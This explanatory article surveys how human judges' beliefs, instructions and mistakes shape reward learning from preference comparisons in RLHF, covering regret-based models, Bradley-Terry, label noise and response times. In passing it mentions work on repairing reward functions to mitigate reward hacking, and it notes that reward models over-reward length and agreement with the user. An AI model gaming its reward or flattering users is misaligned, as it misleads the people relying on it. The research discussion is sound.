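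To see whether beliefs affect real judges, Dandekar and colleagues ran a driving study. Participants compared 15 pairs of simulated driving videos. In each pair, both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks. The researchers then randomly removed eight to make the groups equal, leaving 138 people, 46 in each group.

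People who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs of one person from each group, ignoring ties, the person who saw the crash gave the more cautious answers about 66% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.229 for the crash video and 0.847 for the good driving). The analysis used only answers in which participants said they were extremely confident, so it doesn't show how the videos affect less confident judges.

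The crash video lowered people's opinion of the car, according to GPT-4's ratings of their written comments. But it may also have reminded them how bad crashes are. Someone who now cares more about safety would give the same answers as someone who now trusts the car less, and the study can't separate the two. A learner should make the car more cautious however well it drives if people care more about safety, but only until it drives better if they trust it less.

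### When judges can't recognise a good decision

The main weakness of regret is that it assumes judges can tell good decisions from bad ones. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this "will be less true in domains where the human has less expertise". A beginner watching chess may call a queen sacrifice a blunder when it forces a win. A learner that assumes regret will infer that the sacrifice was a mistake, and contrastive preference learning will train the agent to avoid it. But the beginner still knows what counts as winning, and an agent that learned only that goal could find the sacrifice itself.

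In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, an agent in a grid has to reach a treasure quickly. The judge wrongly believes that the grid wraps round, so that leaving on the left brings the agent back on the right, near the treasure. The judge therefore prefers a segment in which the agent moves left. A learner that models the grid correctly, but assumes that the judge compares segments by regret, infers that there is a large reward on the left, because that would make moving left a good decision.

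The bootstrapped return avoids this by capturing the false belief in a separate function. The learner fits two functions at once, a reward for each step and a value for the segment's final state. It attributes the judge's enthusiasm for the left edge to the value function, then discards that function and trains the agent on the reward alone. The learner can tell the two functions apart because the value affects a choice only through a segment's final state, while the reward also counts in the states before it.

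Marklund and Van Roy prove that this recovers the judge's goals if two conditions hold: some reward function describes what the judge wants over the long run, and the judge compares segments by imagining how each would continue, using one consistent picture of the future. That picture can be wrong. The theorem covers tasks that continue forever, where adding a constant to the rewards does no harm.

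They also compare what happens when the learner's assumption differs from the judge's rule. The table shows whether unlimited choices from the judge would lead the learner to a reward that matches the judge's goals. For judges who use regret, they assume the learner knows how the environment really works.

| What the judge compares | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
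|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with true beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Assuming the bootstrapped return is the safest choice in this table, but it does not help with a judge who compares decisions and misunderstands the world. It also needs a lot of data. In a simulation with a five-by-five grid, two judges wanted the agent to reach the same corner, but one believed the grid wrapped around at the edges. The learner recovered the same reward from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range. Knox and colleagues had 1,812 comparisons from people for a much larger grid. Marklund and Van Roy did not test the method on people.

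Developers can reduce the problem by choosing pairs carefully. If both segments end in the same state, the judge's beliefs about the future cancel out, and Marklund and Van Roy's learner needed fewer comparisons with such pairs. If the segments also start in the same state and actions have predictable results, all three rules rank them identically. The same is true of whole runs from a shared start, even if they end in different states, because the judge has nothing left to predict after a run ends.

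*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole runs because its judges are simulated, and labelling short segments by partial return would have produced choices unlike those people make. Comparing whole runs makes it harder to determine which of the many decisions in a run deserve the credit. But a whole run may be easier for a non-expert to judge, just as a beginner at chess can see who won without being able to tell whether a queen sacrifice was wise.

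## Instructing judges to answer as the learner assumes

When a judge compares answers by a different rule from the one the learner assumes, a developer can either change the learner's rule or ask the judge to use the rule the learner already assumes.

Suppose a van has to reach a destination and each move costs a dollar. A coin next to its starting point, on the side away from the destination, pays a dollar every time the van drives onto it. On path A, the van drives onto the coin, back, and onto it again, for a total of −1. On path B, it drives three squares towards the destination, for a total of −3. A judge who wants the van to earn as much as possible can truthfully answer A to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and B to "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Path B is the better decision because it leaves the van four squares closer to its destination. The judge has the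 same goal in both cases, and a learner that knows which question the judge answered can interpret either reply correctly.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of steering judges towards a rule: showing them the relevant number, training them, and rewording the question. They used the van game from Knox and colleagues' earlier study and again taught all the judges the game's rewards first. A 2026 revision added two follow-up experiments.

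Each experiment randomly assigned people to a steered group or a control group. The table shows how often their answers matched those the target rule would give if applied without error. The last column shows whether a learner that assumed the target rule reached near-optimal behaviour more often with the steered group's answers than with the control group's.

| What changed | Target rule | Control | Steered | Learned behaviour |
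|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
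| Question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Question, random outcomes | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| Question, random outcomes | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

### Showing judges the numbers

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each segment's partial return, labelled "score", 43 saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost", and 42 saw neither. Everyone answered "Which shows better behavior?" for 35 to 50 pairs of segments. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but the share of answers matching the rule based on the displayed number rose from about half to about three-quarters.

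The mix of pairs may explain part of that rise. A second round of labelling, with 55 more people, used pairs in which one segment ended early. These pairs accounted for 46% of the partial-return group's answers and 41% of the regret group's, but 21% of the control group's. If the percentages in the table pool both rounds, and the extra pairs were easier, the steered groups had an advantage.

Developers can't use this method directly, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function they are trying to learn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

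### Training judges to follow a rule

The second experiment had ten people per group, and each person judged 50 pairs. Those in the steered groups learned to calculate the relevant quantity and practised on three segments with corrections. They then labelled six pairs without guidance, studied a worked example, and labelled twelve more with feedback. They were also told what to ignore. The partial-return group, for example, was told to ignore whether the van looked likely to score more later.

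The groups were also asked different questions. The partial-return group was asked to choose the path with the highest "score so far", and the regret group the one with the highest "biggest possible final score", which ranks paths by regret when both start in the same place. The control group was asked which path they preferred. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the training from that of the new wording.

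Both groups moved towards their target rule, but the partial-return group's answers produced worse behaviour than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the constant that cancels when two segments have the same length. They had chosen pairs to expose that constant in the first experiment, but here the segments came from random moves, and one segment ended early in only 72 of the 500 pairs. When they added 50 pairs in which one van reached the destination early, labelled by a program that knew the rewards, the partial-return learner did better with every group's answers.

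So judges can follow a rule that the learner correctly assumes and still not supply enough information. Yet the partial-return learner found good behaviour from the answers of people trained to use regret. This fits Knox and colleagues' earlier finding that such a learner picks up something close to the optimal advantage. The paper's conclusion that all the training led to better rewards does not account for the partial-return result.

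In the first follow-up, ten new people per group had the same training in the van game, then learned a spaceship game with different rewards and judged segments from it. This is closer to what a developer would need, since a developer could train judges on a game with known rewards and then give them a task whose rewards are unknown. Training in partial return made answers about the spaceship game match that rule much more often, but training in regret had no effect on how often answers matched the regret rule.

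The researchers suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate and the participants also had to learn two games. On a seven-point scale where 1 meant it was "very easy" to stay focused, the regret group averaged 2.4 and the partial-return group 1.2, so neither reported much strain. The regret group also rated their ability to work out the quantity lower, at 4.6 against 6.0, which suggests that the calculation was the problem. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group's answers already matched regret 73% of the time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead, but they have not tested this.

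### Changing only the question

Rewording the question takes much less effort than training judges. The researchers proposed several wordings and chose between them by ranked-choice vote. Nine people per group then judged the van's paths without special training. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" raised matches with partial return by 10 points. But asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly change matches with regret.

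The second follow-up added tunnels that sent the van to a random tunnel elsewhere on the grid. Entering one was a good decision when the van was far from its destination and a bad one when it was close, regardless of where it came out. The tunnels therefore separate regret, which doesn't depend on luck, from the change in expected return, which is the reward the van earned plus the increase in its expected future reward.

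With ten people per group, neither new question significantly moved answers towards its target. The decision-making question produced fewer matches with regret than the plain one. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where the van ended up, but it made their answers significantly more predictable by regret. Wording can clearly affect answers, but the question writers could not reliably predict how.

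### How far the results reach

The significance tests treat hundreds of answers as independent, although in all but the first experiment they came from only nine or ten people per group. If 5% of the variation in whether answers match a rule comes from differences between judges, fifty answers from one judge give only about as much information as 14 independent ones. Chance could then plausibly explain the 10-point effect of the immediate-outcomes question and the 7-point effect of regret training, but it could not easily explain the 22- and 26-point effects of training in partial return. The researchers assessed the learned behaviour by comparing curves, without a significance test, so the improvement after regret training in the new game may also be noise.

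The researchers screened recruits strictly, removing 52 of 109 from the original training and question experiments with the same kinds of check as in the earlier van study. They could screen recruits and mark the practice answers because they had set the rewards, which gave them an answer key. Nobody has such a key for whether one essay is better than another.

Most comparisons of language model outputs also involve only one response to a prompt. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the differences between these rules largely disappear in that case, and they expect their approach to be more useful for training language models on longer tasks. For a long conversation, a developer could ask judges whether a clarifying question helped immediately or whether it was a good decision, but the van experiments don't show whether judges could distinguish the two.

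### Whose values do the answers express?

Instructing judges risks replacing their values with the designer's. After the training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed that the path favoured by their rule was better, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The regret group averaged 6.3, but the partial-return group averaged 4.2. People trained in partial return evidently gave some answers they did not believe.

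Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they leave the judge's reward function alone and change only how the judge uses it to answer. They also checked that the training did not simply teach people the game's rewards better. If it had, the trained group's answers should have fitted both rules better than anyone else's, but each group's answers fitted its own target rule best.

The reply is convincing for instructions about which consequences to count. A judge who prefers one path but picks the other because it has the higher score so far still gives accurate information about the rewards, provided the learner knows what the judge was asked. But participants had learned the designer's dollar values before they judged anything, so the experiments could not show whether instructions would get people to set aside their own values.

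Instructions about which qualities matter are different because they can keep some of the judges' preferences out of the ratings. The guidelines for *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on training models that handle images and text, tell judges rating helpfulness to disregard safety concerns and moral responsibility. However carefully a learner models those ratings, it can't recover how much the judges care about safety. The developer has to collect that information separately and decide how much it should count.

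Whether this instruction is a fault depends on the judges' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes extension, evidence and authority. If judges are there to extend the designer's judgement to more cases, applying the designer's values is their job. If their answers are meant as evidence of what people want, the instruction contaminates that evidence. If they have the authority to decide how the system should behave, the instruction takes part of that decision away from them.

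Outsiders can rarely check which of these is happening. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) studied OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and found that the norms in such systems are deeply embedded and hard to scrutinise. Lambert reports that developers use very detailed instructions, and calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process.

### Judges who know they are training an AI

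Telling judges what their answers are for can change those answers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. According to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU, the study included five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each and payouts from $1 to $6. People who thought their choices would train an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. They kept doing this after learning that their choices no longer trained anything.

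The researchers did not ask participants to explain their choices. Kool told WashU that they may have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking about what the AI would learn. The game also involves the players' own money, while comparing two chatbot answers usually does not.

Either set of choices could be the right one to learn from, depending on what the developer needs. Someone might accept a $1 share when playing for themselves but refuse it when teaching an AI. Accepting shows what they would settle for, while refusing may show how they think the game should be played. A developer predicting users' behaviour needs the choices people make for themselves, but one deciding how an assistant should behave probably needs the choices they make when teaching. Mixing answers from judges who know they are teaching an AI with answers from judges who don't would make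 the two hard to tell apart.

### What written principles leave open

Even thorough guidelines would leave judges a lot of discretion, as *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) shows. For example, a user might feel tired and have trouble concentrating, and the guidelines might contain three reasonable principles: be accurate, refer people to experts, and reduce anxiety. An answer that lists depression, diabetes and a brain tumour as possible causes may be accurate but frightening. "You are healthy for sure!" would reassure the user without any basis. The best response depends on which principle takes priority.

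To measure how often this matters, Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles to two public datasets of human comparisons: PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which response in each pair better followed each principle, or whether neither did. Principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. When every principle that favoured a response favoured the same one, the human judges still chose the other in 28.9% of cases in the Anthropic data and 14.4% in the PKU data.

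The judges had never seen the 21 principles, so they were not disobeying them when they made the choices that Buyl and colleagues call arbitrary. Some of the disagreement may also come from GPT-4o's reading of the principles. In the Anthropic data, DeepSeek-V3 went against GPT-4o's consensus 15.6% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 9.3% of the time. A plausible list of principles would often have failed to predict the judges' choices, but the figures don't show how closely judges would follow a list if they had one.

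A longer list of principles doesn't necessarily help, because it covers more pairs but probably creates more conflicts between principles. Developers have handled the judges' remaining discretion differently. In its early data collection, Anthropic largely let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, while OpenAI selected its labellers partly for their agreement with its researchers. Selecting judges that way can bring in the designer's values even without instructions.

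### Briefing and checking judges

The evidence supports a procedure along these lines:

1. Choose the rule the learner will assume. Before hiring anyone, have a program answer the planned pairs by that rule and check that the learner can recover a known reward. This could have exposed the missing pairs in the partial-return experiment.
2. Turn the rule into an everyday question. Test it against "Which do you prefer?" on randomly assigned groups, and compare the groups judge by judge, since answers from the same person are not independent.
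3. List the qualities that should count and rank any that are likely to conflict. Tell judges which trade-offs are theirs to make.
4. Give every judge the same account of how their answers will be used and how capable the finished system should be. Dandekar and colleagues found that judges' impressions of an agent can affect their choices.
5. Let judges practise on pairs for which different rules give different answers, and explain the right answer each time. Keep this short, because training roughly doubled the length of a session in the van study, from about 15 minutes to 30.
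6. Mix similar pairs into the real work. Practice scores may not be enough: everyone trained in partial return followed the rule equally well in the last practice round, and among the ten people trained in regret, practice scores did not predict later answers.
7. Ask judges afterwards how often they agreed with the rule, and have them describe cases where they didn't. Frequent disagreement may mean that the instructions exclude something the judges care about, so review the instructions before discarding anyone's answers.

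## Modelling judges' mistakes

Even well-instructed judges make mistakes, so the learner has to assume something about how they go wrong. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that mistakes are random and become rarer as the difference in value between the two outputs grows. Researchers have proposed many richer descriptions, but under all of them, a choice alone doesn't show whether the judge wanted the chosen output or misjudged it.

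### The rationality parameter

The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. It makes the chance of picking an option proportional to $e^{\beta v}$, where $v$ is the option's value. For two outputs this becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

$\beta$ is the rationality parameter from the earlier sections. At 0 the judge chooses at random, and as $\beta$ rises the judge comes closer to always picking the better output. Bradley-Terry sets it to 1 for everyone. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses it to represent a judge's ability, so how many labels are right depends on both that ability and the difference in value between the two outputs.

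If $\beta$ is the same for every comparison, its exact value hardly matters, because doubling it halves every fitted difference in value without changing the ranking. A $\beta$ that varies between comparisons causes problems, because choices depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the difference in value.

Suppose judges compare two greetings and then two prescriptions. The warmer greeting is worth 0.4 more to them, and they can tell which one is warmer, so $\beta$ is 1. The right dose is worth 4 more, but they can barely tell which dose is right, so $\beta$ is 0.1. Multiplying $\beta$ by the difference in value gives 0.4 in both cases, so 60% of judges pick the better output each time. A reward model trained with $\beta$ fixed at 1 would assign a difference of 0.4 to both pairs, as if people cared no more about the dose than about the greeting.

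### Allowing for random answers

Bradley-Terry predicts that when one output is better by 8, only about three judges in 10,000 will pick the other. People press the wrong button more often than that. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that judges answer completely at random 10% of the time, since people's error rate doesn't fall to zero however obvious the answer is. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so the formula becomes

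$$P(A \succ B) = 0.9\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + 0.05$$

A difference of 2 now predicts that judges choose A 84% of the time, not 88%, and no difference can predict more than 95%.

This mostly affects how the fit responds to choices that the reward model rates as unlikely. Suppose the reward model scores A higher by 8 and a judge picks B. Under plain Bradley-Terry the loss is 8, and the fit pulls the two scores together with almost its full force. With the allowance the loss is 3, and the pull is about 170 times weaker. This helps if the judge picked B by accident, but it weakens the correction just as much if the judge was right and the reward model was badly wrong.

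The allowance for mistakes can also be too large. If 97% of judges really do prefer A, plain Bradley-Terry fits a score difference of 3.48. The adjusted formula can't give a probability as high as 97%, so fitting it keeps pushing the scores further apart.

Allowing for random answers does almost nothing about errors that tend to favour one output. In the earlier example of a polished wrong answer, where the true difference was 2.5, the allowance raises the fitted difference from 0.39 to 0.43 when 40% of judges notice the error. When only 10% notice, it increases the wrong answer's lead from 0.27 to 0.30. Random answers are as likely to favour one output as the other, so the allowance enlarges the fitted differences without changing which output scores higher.

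### Why choices can't separate goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a program can't work out from behaviour alone what kind of mistakes a person makes. They describe a person as a reward function, which holds what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all the person's biases and errors, but the program has data only on the actions.

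Take a reader who always picks the more assured of two answers about a drug, even when it is wrong. At least four pairs fit:

| What the reader wants | How the reader chooses |
|---|---|
| Assured answers | Picks what they want |
| Nothing in particular | Picks the assured answer regardless |
| Hesitant answers | Picks the opposite of what they want |
| Correct answers | Takes assurance as a sign of correctness |

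Most of us would bet on the last row. Bradley-Terry assumes the first.

The general proof is that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. More observations don't help, because the proof holds even if the program knows exactly what the person does. If the reader switches to the hesitant answer once a pharmacist has marked it correct, anyone can extend the first three explanations to cover that too.

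Scientists usually solve this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that this preference makes the problem worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. A program for the first row needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines saying that the person wants whatever they do. A program for the last row must also describe how people come to trust a confident tone, so it is longer. Reversing both the wants and the planner, as in the third row, adds hardly any length. These claims depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is short. The researchers argue, without a full proof, that the claims hold in any reasonable language.

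They conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about people's goals or errors that observation can't supply. This is less hopeless than it sounds because, as they point out, people constantly judge one another to be irrational and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions.

Two modest assumptions help a lot with comparisons. If the developer assumes that judges try to pick the output they think is better, the second and third rows can be ruled out. If the developer also assumes that people asking about a drug want correct information, questions with known answers can be used to measure how often a confident tone misleads them. Without the second assumption, the developer can't count wrong choices as mistakes, because a reader who really did prefer confident falsehoods would get the same score.

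Lang and Forré propose a condition, belief model covering, that makes their method of correcting for a judge's beliefs less dependent on an exact model of those beliefs. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour on many similar tasks, and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge.

### How accurate must the model of the judge be?

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines what happens when the assumptions about human behaviour are nearly right. Its results concern demonstrations, where a person performs a task and a program infers the goal, but much of the mathematics also applies to comparisons.

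Even an arbitrarily small gap between the assumed model and the real person can lead the program to a squared error more than half the largest possible. Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter $\theta$ determines which numbers they like: low ones if $\theta$ is near 0, high ones if it is near 1. The program is given one choice, the number 1, and infers that $\theta$ is near 1. But the person's $\theta$ is really near 0, and they also have an odd attraction to numbers extremely close to 1. The assumed model describes the person almost perfectly outside that narrow range.

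Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the bias would have to occur exactly where the data fall. With only two options, a judge's bias can't be confined to a small part of a continuous range. But comparisons have their own weakness when judges are nearly unanimous. Suppose a judge answers at random 2% of the time and the learner assumes plain Bradley-Terry. The learner will estimate a true reward difference of 2 as 1.93, which is harmless, but a true difference of 8 as 4.56.

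The good news is a limit on the error. Write $\theta^*$ for the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ for the ones the program infers. Under a condition explained below,

$$\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real choices and the assumed model's predictions, both taken at the true reward. It is the extra cross-entropy loss from predicting with the wrong model. The number $c$ measures how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change.

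With unlimited data, the program picks the parameters $\tilde\theta$ with the lowest loss. Because the loss curves by at least $c$ in every direction, the true parameters $\theta^*$ have a loss at least $\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2$ higher. Their loss is also at most $D$ above the lowest that any model can achieve, so $\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2$ is at most $D$.

The condition is that the loss curves this way, which mathematicians call strong log-concavity. Hong and colleagues require it of both the person's real behaviour and the assumed model, though the argument just given needs it only of the model. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it must not become attractive again. This can fail even in a three-by-three grid. In their example, going up is the best move when the parameter $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not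 in between. Seeing someone go up then suggests either a low $\theta$ or a high one, and a small error in the model can shift the program's estimate from one to the other.

Bradley-Terry satisfies the condition as long as the differences are limited, but $c$ can be tiny. For a single pair whose difference can't exceed 2, the factor $2/c$ is 19. If the difference can reach 8, the factor is about 6,000, and the limit guarantees very little. The limit is also on the squared distance from the true reward, so halving the model's error reduces the guaranteed distance by only 29%.

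The test results were better than one would expect from these numbers. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated the role of chance, and the error in the inferred reward stayed small when the model of the person was nearly right. They then had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The program had to infer where the pad was. Its estimates steadily improved as the researchers moved its model of the player from a near-perfect pilot towards the real players.

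The real player in that test was a program trained to imitate the ten people's pooled games. The researchers improved the model by mixing in more and more of that same program, so the model was bound to end up exactly right. A developer who improves a model of human judges by guesswork has no such guarantee. The ten people also came from AI research groups at Berkeley, and the program had just one number to learn.

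### When known mistakes help

A person's irrationality can help an AI learn their rewards if the AI knows what form it takes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and Boltzmann noise, and gave the learner an exact description of each. In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds, at some level of severity, revealed more about the person's rewards than perfect rationality did.

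One of their grids shows why. A large reward worth 4 lies beyond a hole in the ice, and a small one, worth either 1 or 0, lies nearby. A rational person always goes round the hole to the large reward, so the learner can't infer the small reward's value from their path. A short-sighted person stops at the small reward if it is worth 1. If the learner knows that the person is short-sighted, it can tell from their path whether the small reward is worth 1 or 0.

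A driving simulation gave a similar result. The learner had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four led to much the same driving, so the learner found out almost nothing. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the learner gained about half of the information it needed. Comparisons can work the same way. In the earlier gamble, the judge's rate of mistakes showed whether the risk was worth taking.

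The benefit depends on knowing which mistake people make. When Chan and colleagues had the learner assume Boltzmann rationality for people with other biases, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its starting guess. In the grid, this learner sees a short-sighted person take the small reward and infers that the large one can't be worth much more. This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues, because treating a short-sighted person as far-sighted is not a small error.

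However, learners that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength usually did better than learners that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness helped. These results are the best support for the reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, but they all come from simulated people who each had one well-defined bias, while real judges combine several.

Chan and colleagues also suggest training people to behave short-sightedly, but the van study's training in partial return shows this can backfire when the questions are uninformative.

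### Letting reliability depend on the question

The most direct repair for the greeting and the prescription is to stop using one $\beta$ for both. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, adjust Bradley-Terry for how well a judge's answer is likely to match what that judge really values. They start from the observation that reward models often put too much weight on length and on agreeing with the user, and too little on factual correctness. A simple way to write such an adjustment is

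$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta(x, j)\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

where $\beta(x,j)$ is the reliability of judge $j$ on question $x$. If the learner knows that $\beta$ is 0.1 for the prescriptions, it reads the 60% as a difference of 4. It also gives each of those answers about a hundredth of the weight that it gives an equally divided answer with a $\beta$ of 1. The reward model therefore learns what correctness is worth mainly from questions that judges can answer, and carries this over to the ones they can't.

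In a setting where judges were likely to be unreliable, Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models gave factuality more weight than those from existing methods. The adjustment can be used in both ordinary reward modelling and Direct Preference Optimization.

This method also needs an estimate of the judge's reliability that doesn't come from the choices themselves. The estimate can come from questions with known answers or from facts about the judge, such as a pharmacy degree. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* instead estimates each worker's competence along with the rewards (see the next section).

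Developers can also model judges' mistakes indirectly by making a normative assumption, such as that judges value correctness equally on every question. If the reward gap between correct and incorrect answers is 3 on easy questions but only 0.4 on hard ones, the learner can then attribute the smaller gap to difficulty. This would be wrong wherever people care less about correctness, as they might for the date of a minor battle.

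A positive $\beta$ can't reverse a mistaken preference. If $\beta$ is set to 0.1 for comparisons where only 10% of judges notice the fault in a polished answer, the learner scales the wrong answer's lead from 0.27 up to 2.7. The low weight on these comparisons limits the damage only if there are enough easier questions to outweigh them. It would be safer to reduce only the influence of correctness in the model of the judge, because these judges see polish perfectly well but can't see correctness.

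### Tolerating flipped labels

Another family of methods assumes that judges know what they prefer but that some labels come out reversed. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes the standard formula, in which $q$ is the chance that a judge reports the label the model would expect:

$$P(A \succ B) = q\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + (1-q)\,\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

With $q$ at 0.95, this is the 2017 allowance for 10% random answers. A single $q$ above one half needs no extra data, since the developer can choose it in advance. But, like the allowance, it can't change which output comes first.

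Flips aren't equally likely on every question, so Xu, Ye and colleagues let the probability vary in their method, Flipping-Aware Direct Preference Optimization. They first model the judge's intention, then separately model the outside influences that reverse the label. This describes non-experts much better than a fixed probability does, but it also brings back a smaller version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

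When 10% of judges notice the error, 43% pick the correct answer. One explanation is that judges prefer the wrong answer by 0.27 and their labels never flip. Another is that they prefer the correct answer by 2.5 but report the expected label only 42% of the time. Both explanations produce the same 43%, so the learner needs outside evidence about when labels flip, such as checked answers to similar questions, to distinguish them. A learner that assumes most labels are right will fit the first explanation.

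Some methods estimate how likely each label is to be correct, then down-weight or discard the doubtful ones. They usually treat a label as doubtful when it contradicts what the reward model has learned so far. This works when mistakes are scattered, but if only one judge in ten notices a wrong dose, that judge's correct labels will look like mistakes.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tested this kind of weakness on simulated robot tasks, using errors that depended on particular features of the behaviour or on how close the comparison was. In some of these settings, a leading noise-robust method performed significantly worse. Developers who test a robust loss only by reversing labels at random can therefore overestimate how well it protects against non-experts' errors.

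### Gains, losses and risk

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments on risky choices, describes a more specific departure from rationality. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and losses weigh more. Chan and colleagues simulated it by passing each reward through the function

$$f(r) = \begin{cases} \log(1+r) & \text{if } r \ge 0 \\ -c\,\log(1+|r|) & \text{if } r < 0 \end{cases}$$

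where $c$ sets how much worse losses feel. The logarithm makes each extra unit of gain or loss matter less than the one before.

In the earlier gamble, with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10, someone who maximises the average reward accepts once the prize exceeds 10. Someone with $c$ at 2 feels the loss as −4.8 and accepts only once the prize exceeds 120. If that person hesitates over a prize of 120, a learner that assumes people weigh gains and losses equally infers that the loss is worth −120, twelve times its real size. A system trained on that reward would give up large gains to avoid the risk. A learner that is given the function recovers the true loss of 10.

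This was the only one of the eight biases that never made a simulated person more informative than a rational one, at any strength. Modelling it correctly can still prevent a misreading.

Using this model requires comparisons in which the gains, losses, odds and judge's reference point are known. Usually none of these is known when a judge compares two chatbot answers. The model also doesn't correct for ignorance, since a loss-averse judge who can't recognise the wrong dose will still miss it. Someone also has to decide whether loss aversion is a mistake. A patient who fears a side effect more than the averages justify may want an assistant that gives it the same weight, and choice data can't settle whether the assistant should.

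### Response times

People tend to answer quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options are close. A website can easily record response times, so several research groups have used them to measure strength of preference.

Most of them rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology. It describes a judge who gathers evidence moment by moment. A running total drifts towards the better output at a speed $d$, equal to the difference in value, and wobbles at random on the way. The judge picks A when the total reaches a threshold $a$, or B when it reaches $-a$. The chance of choosing A and the average decision time are then

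$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(2ad), \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{a}{d}\tanh(ad)$$

Without the response times, this model is Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 2a$, so the rationality parameter measures the judge's caution. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a result that follows from the model. If choices count as +1 for A and −1 for B, the average choice divided by the average response time equals $d/a$.

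Times help most where choices stop being informative. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, derive the error of a method that uses both. For one pair that judges compare repeatedly, with $a$ set to 1 and time in arbitrary units, their formulas give:

| Difference in value | Judges who pick the better output | Average time | Times as many comparisons needed without response times |
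|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 186 |

It is hard to tell a reward difference of 4 from a difference of 2 by counting choices, because almost all judges agree in both cases. But judges answer about twice as fast when the difference is 4.

Response times can also separate carelessness from indifference. Suppose two judges each pick A 73% of the time. One is cautious, with $a$ at 1 and a difference of 0.5, and the other is hasty, with $a$ at 0.5 and a difference of 1. Their choices alone don't distinguish them, but the hasty judge answers four times as fast, which shows that this judge has the stronger preference.

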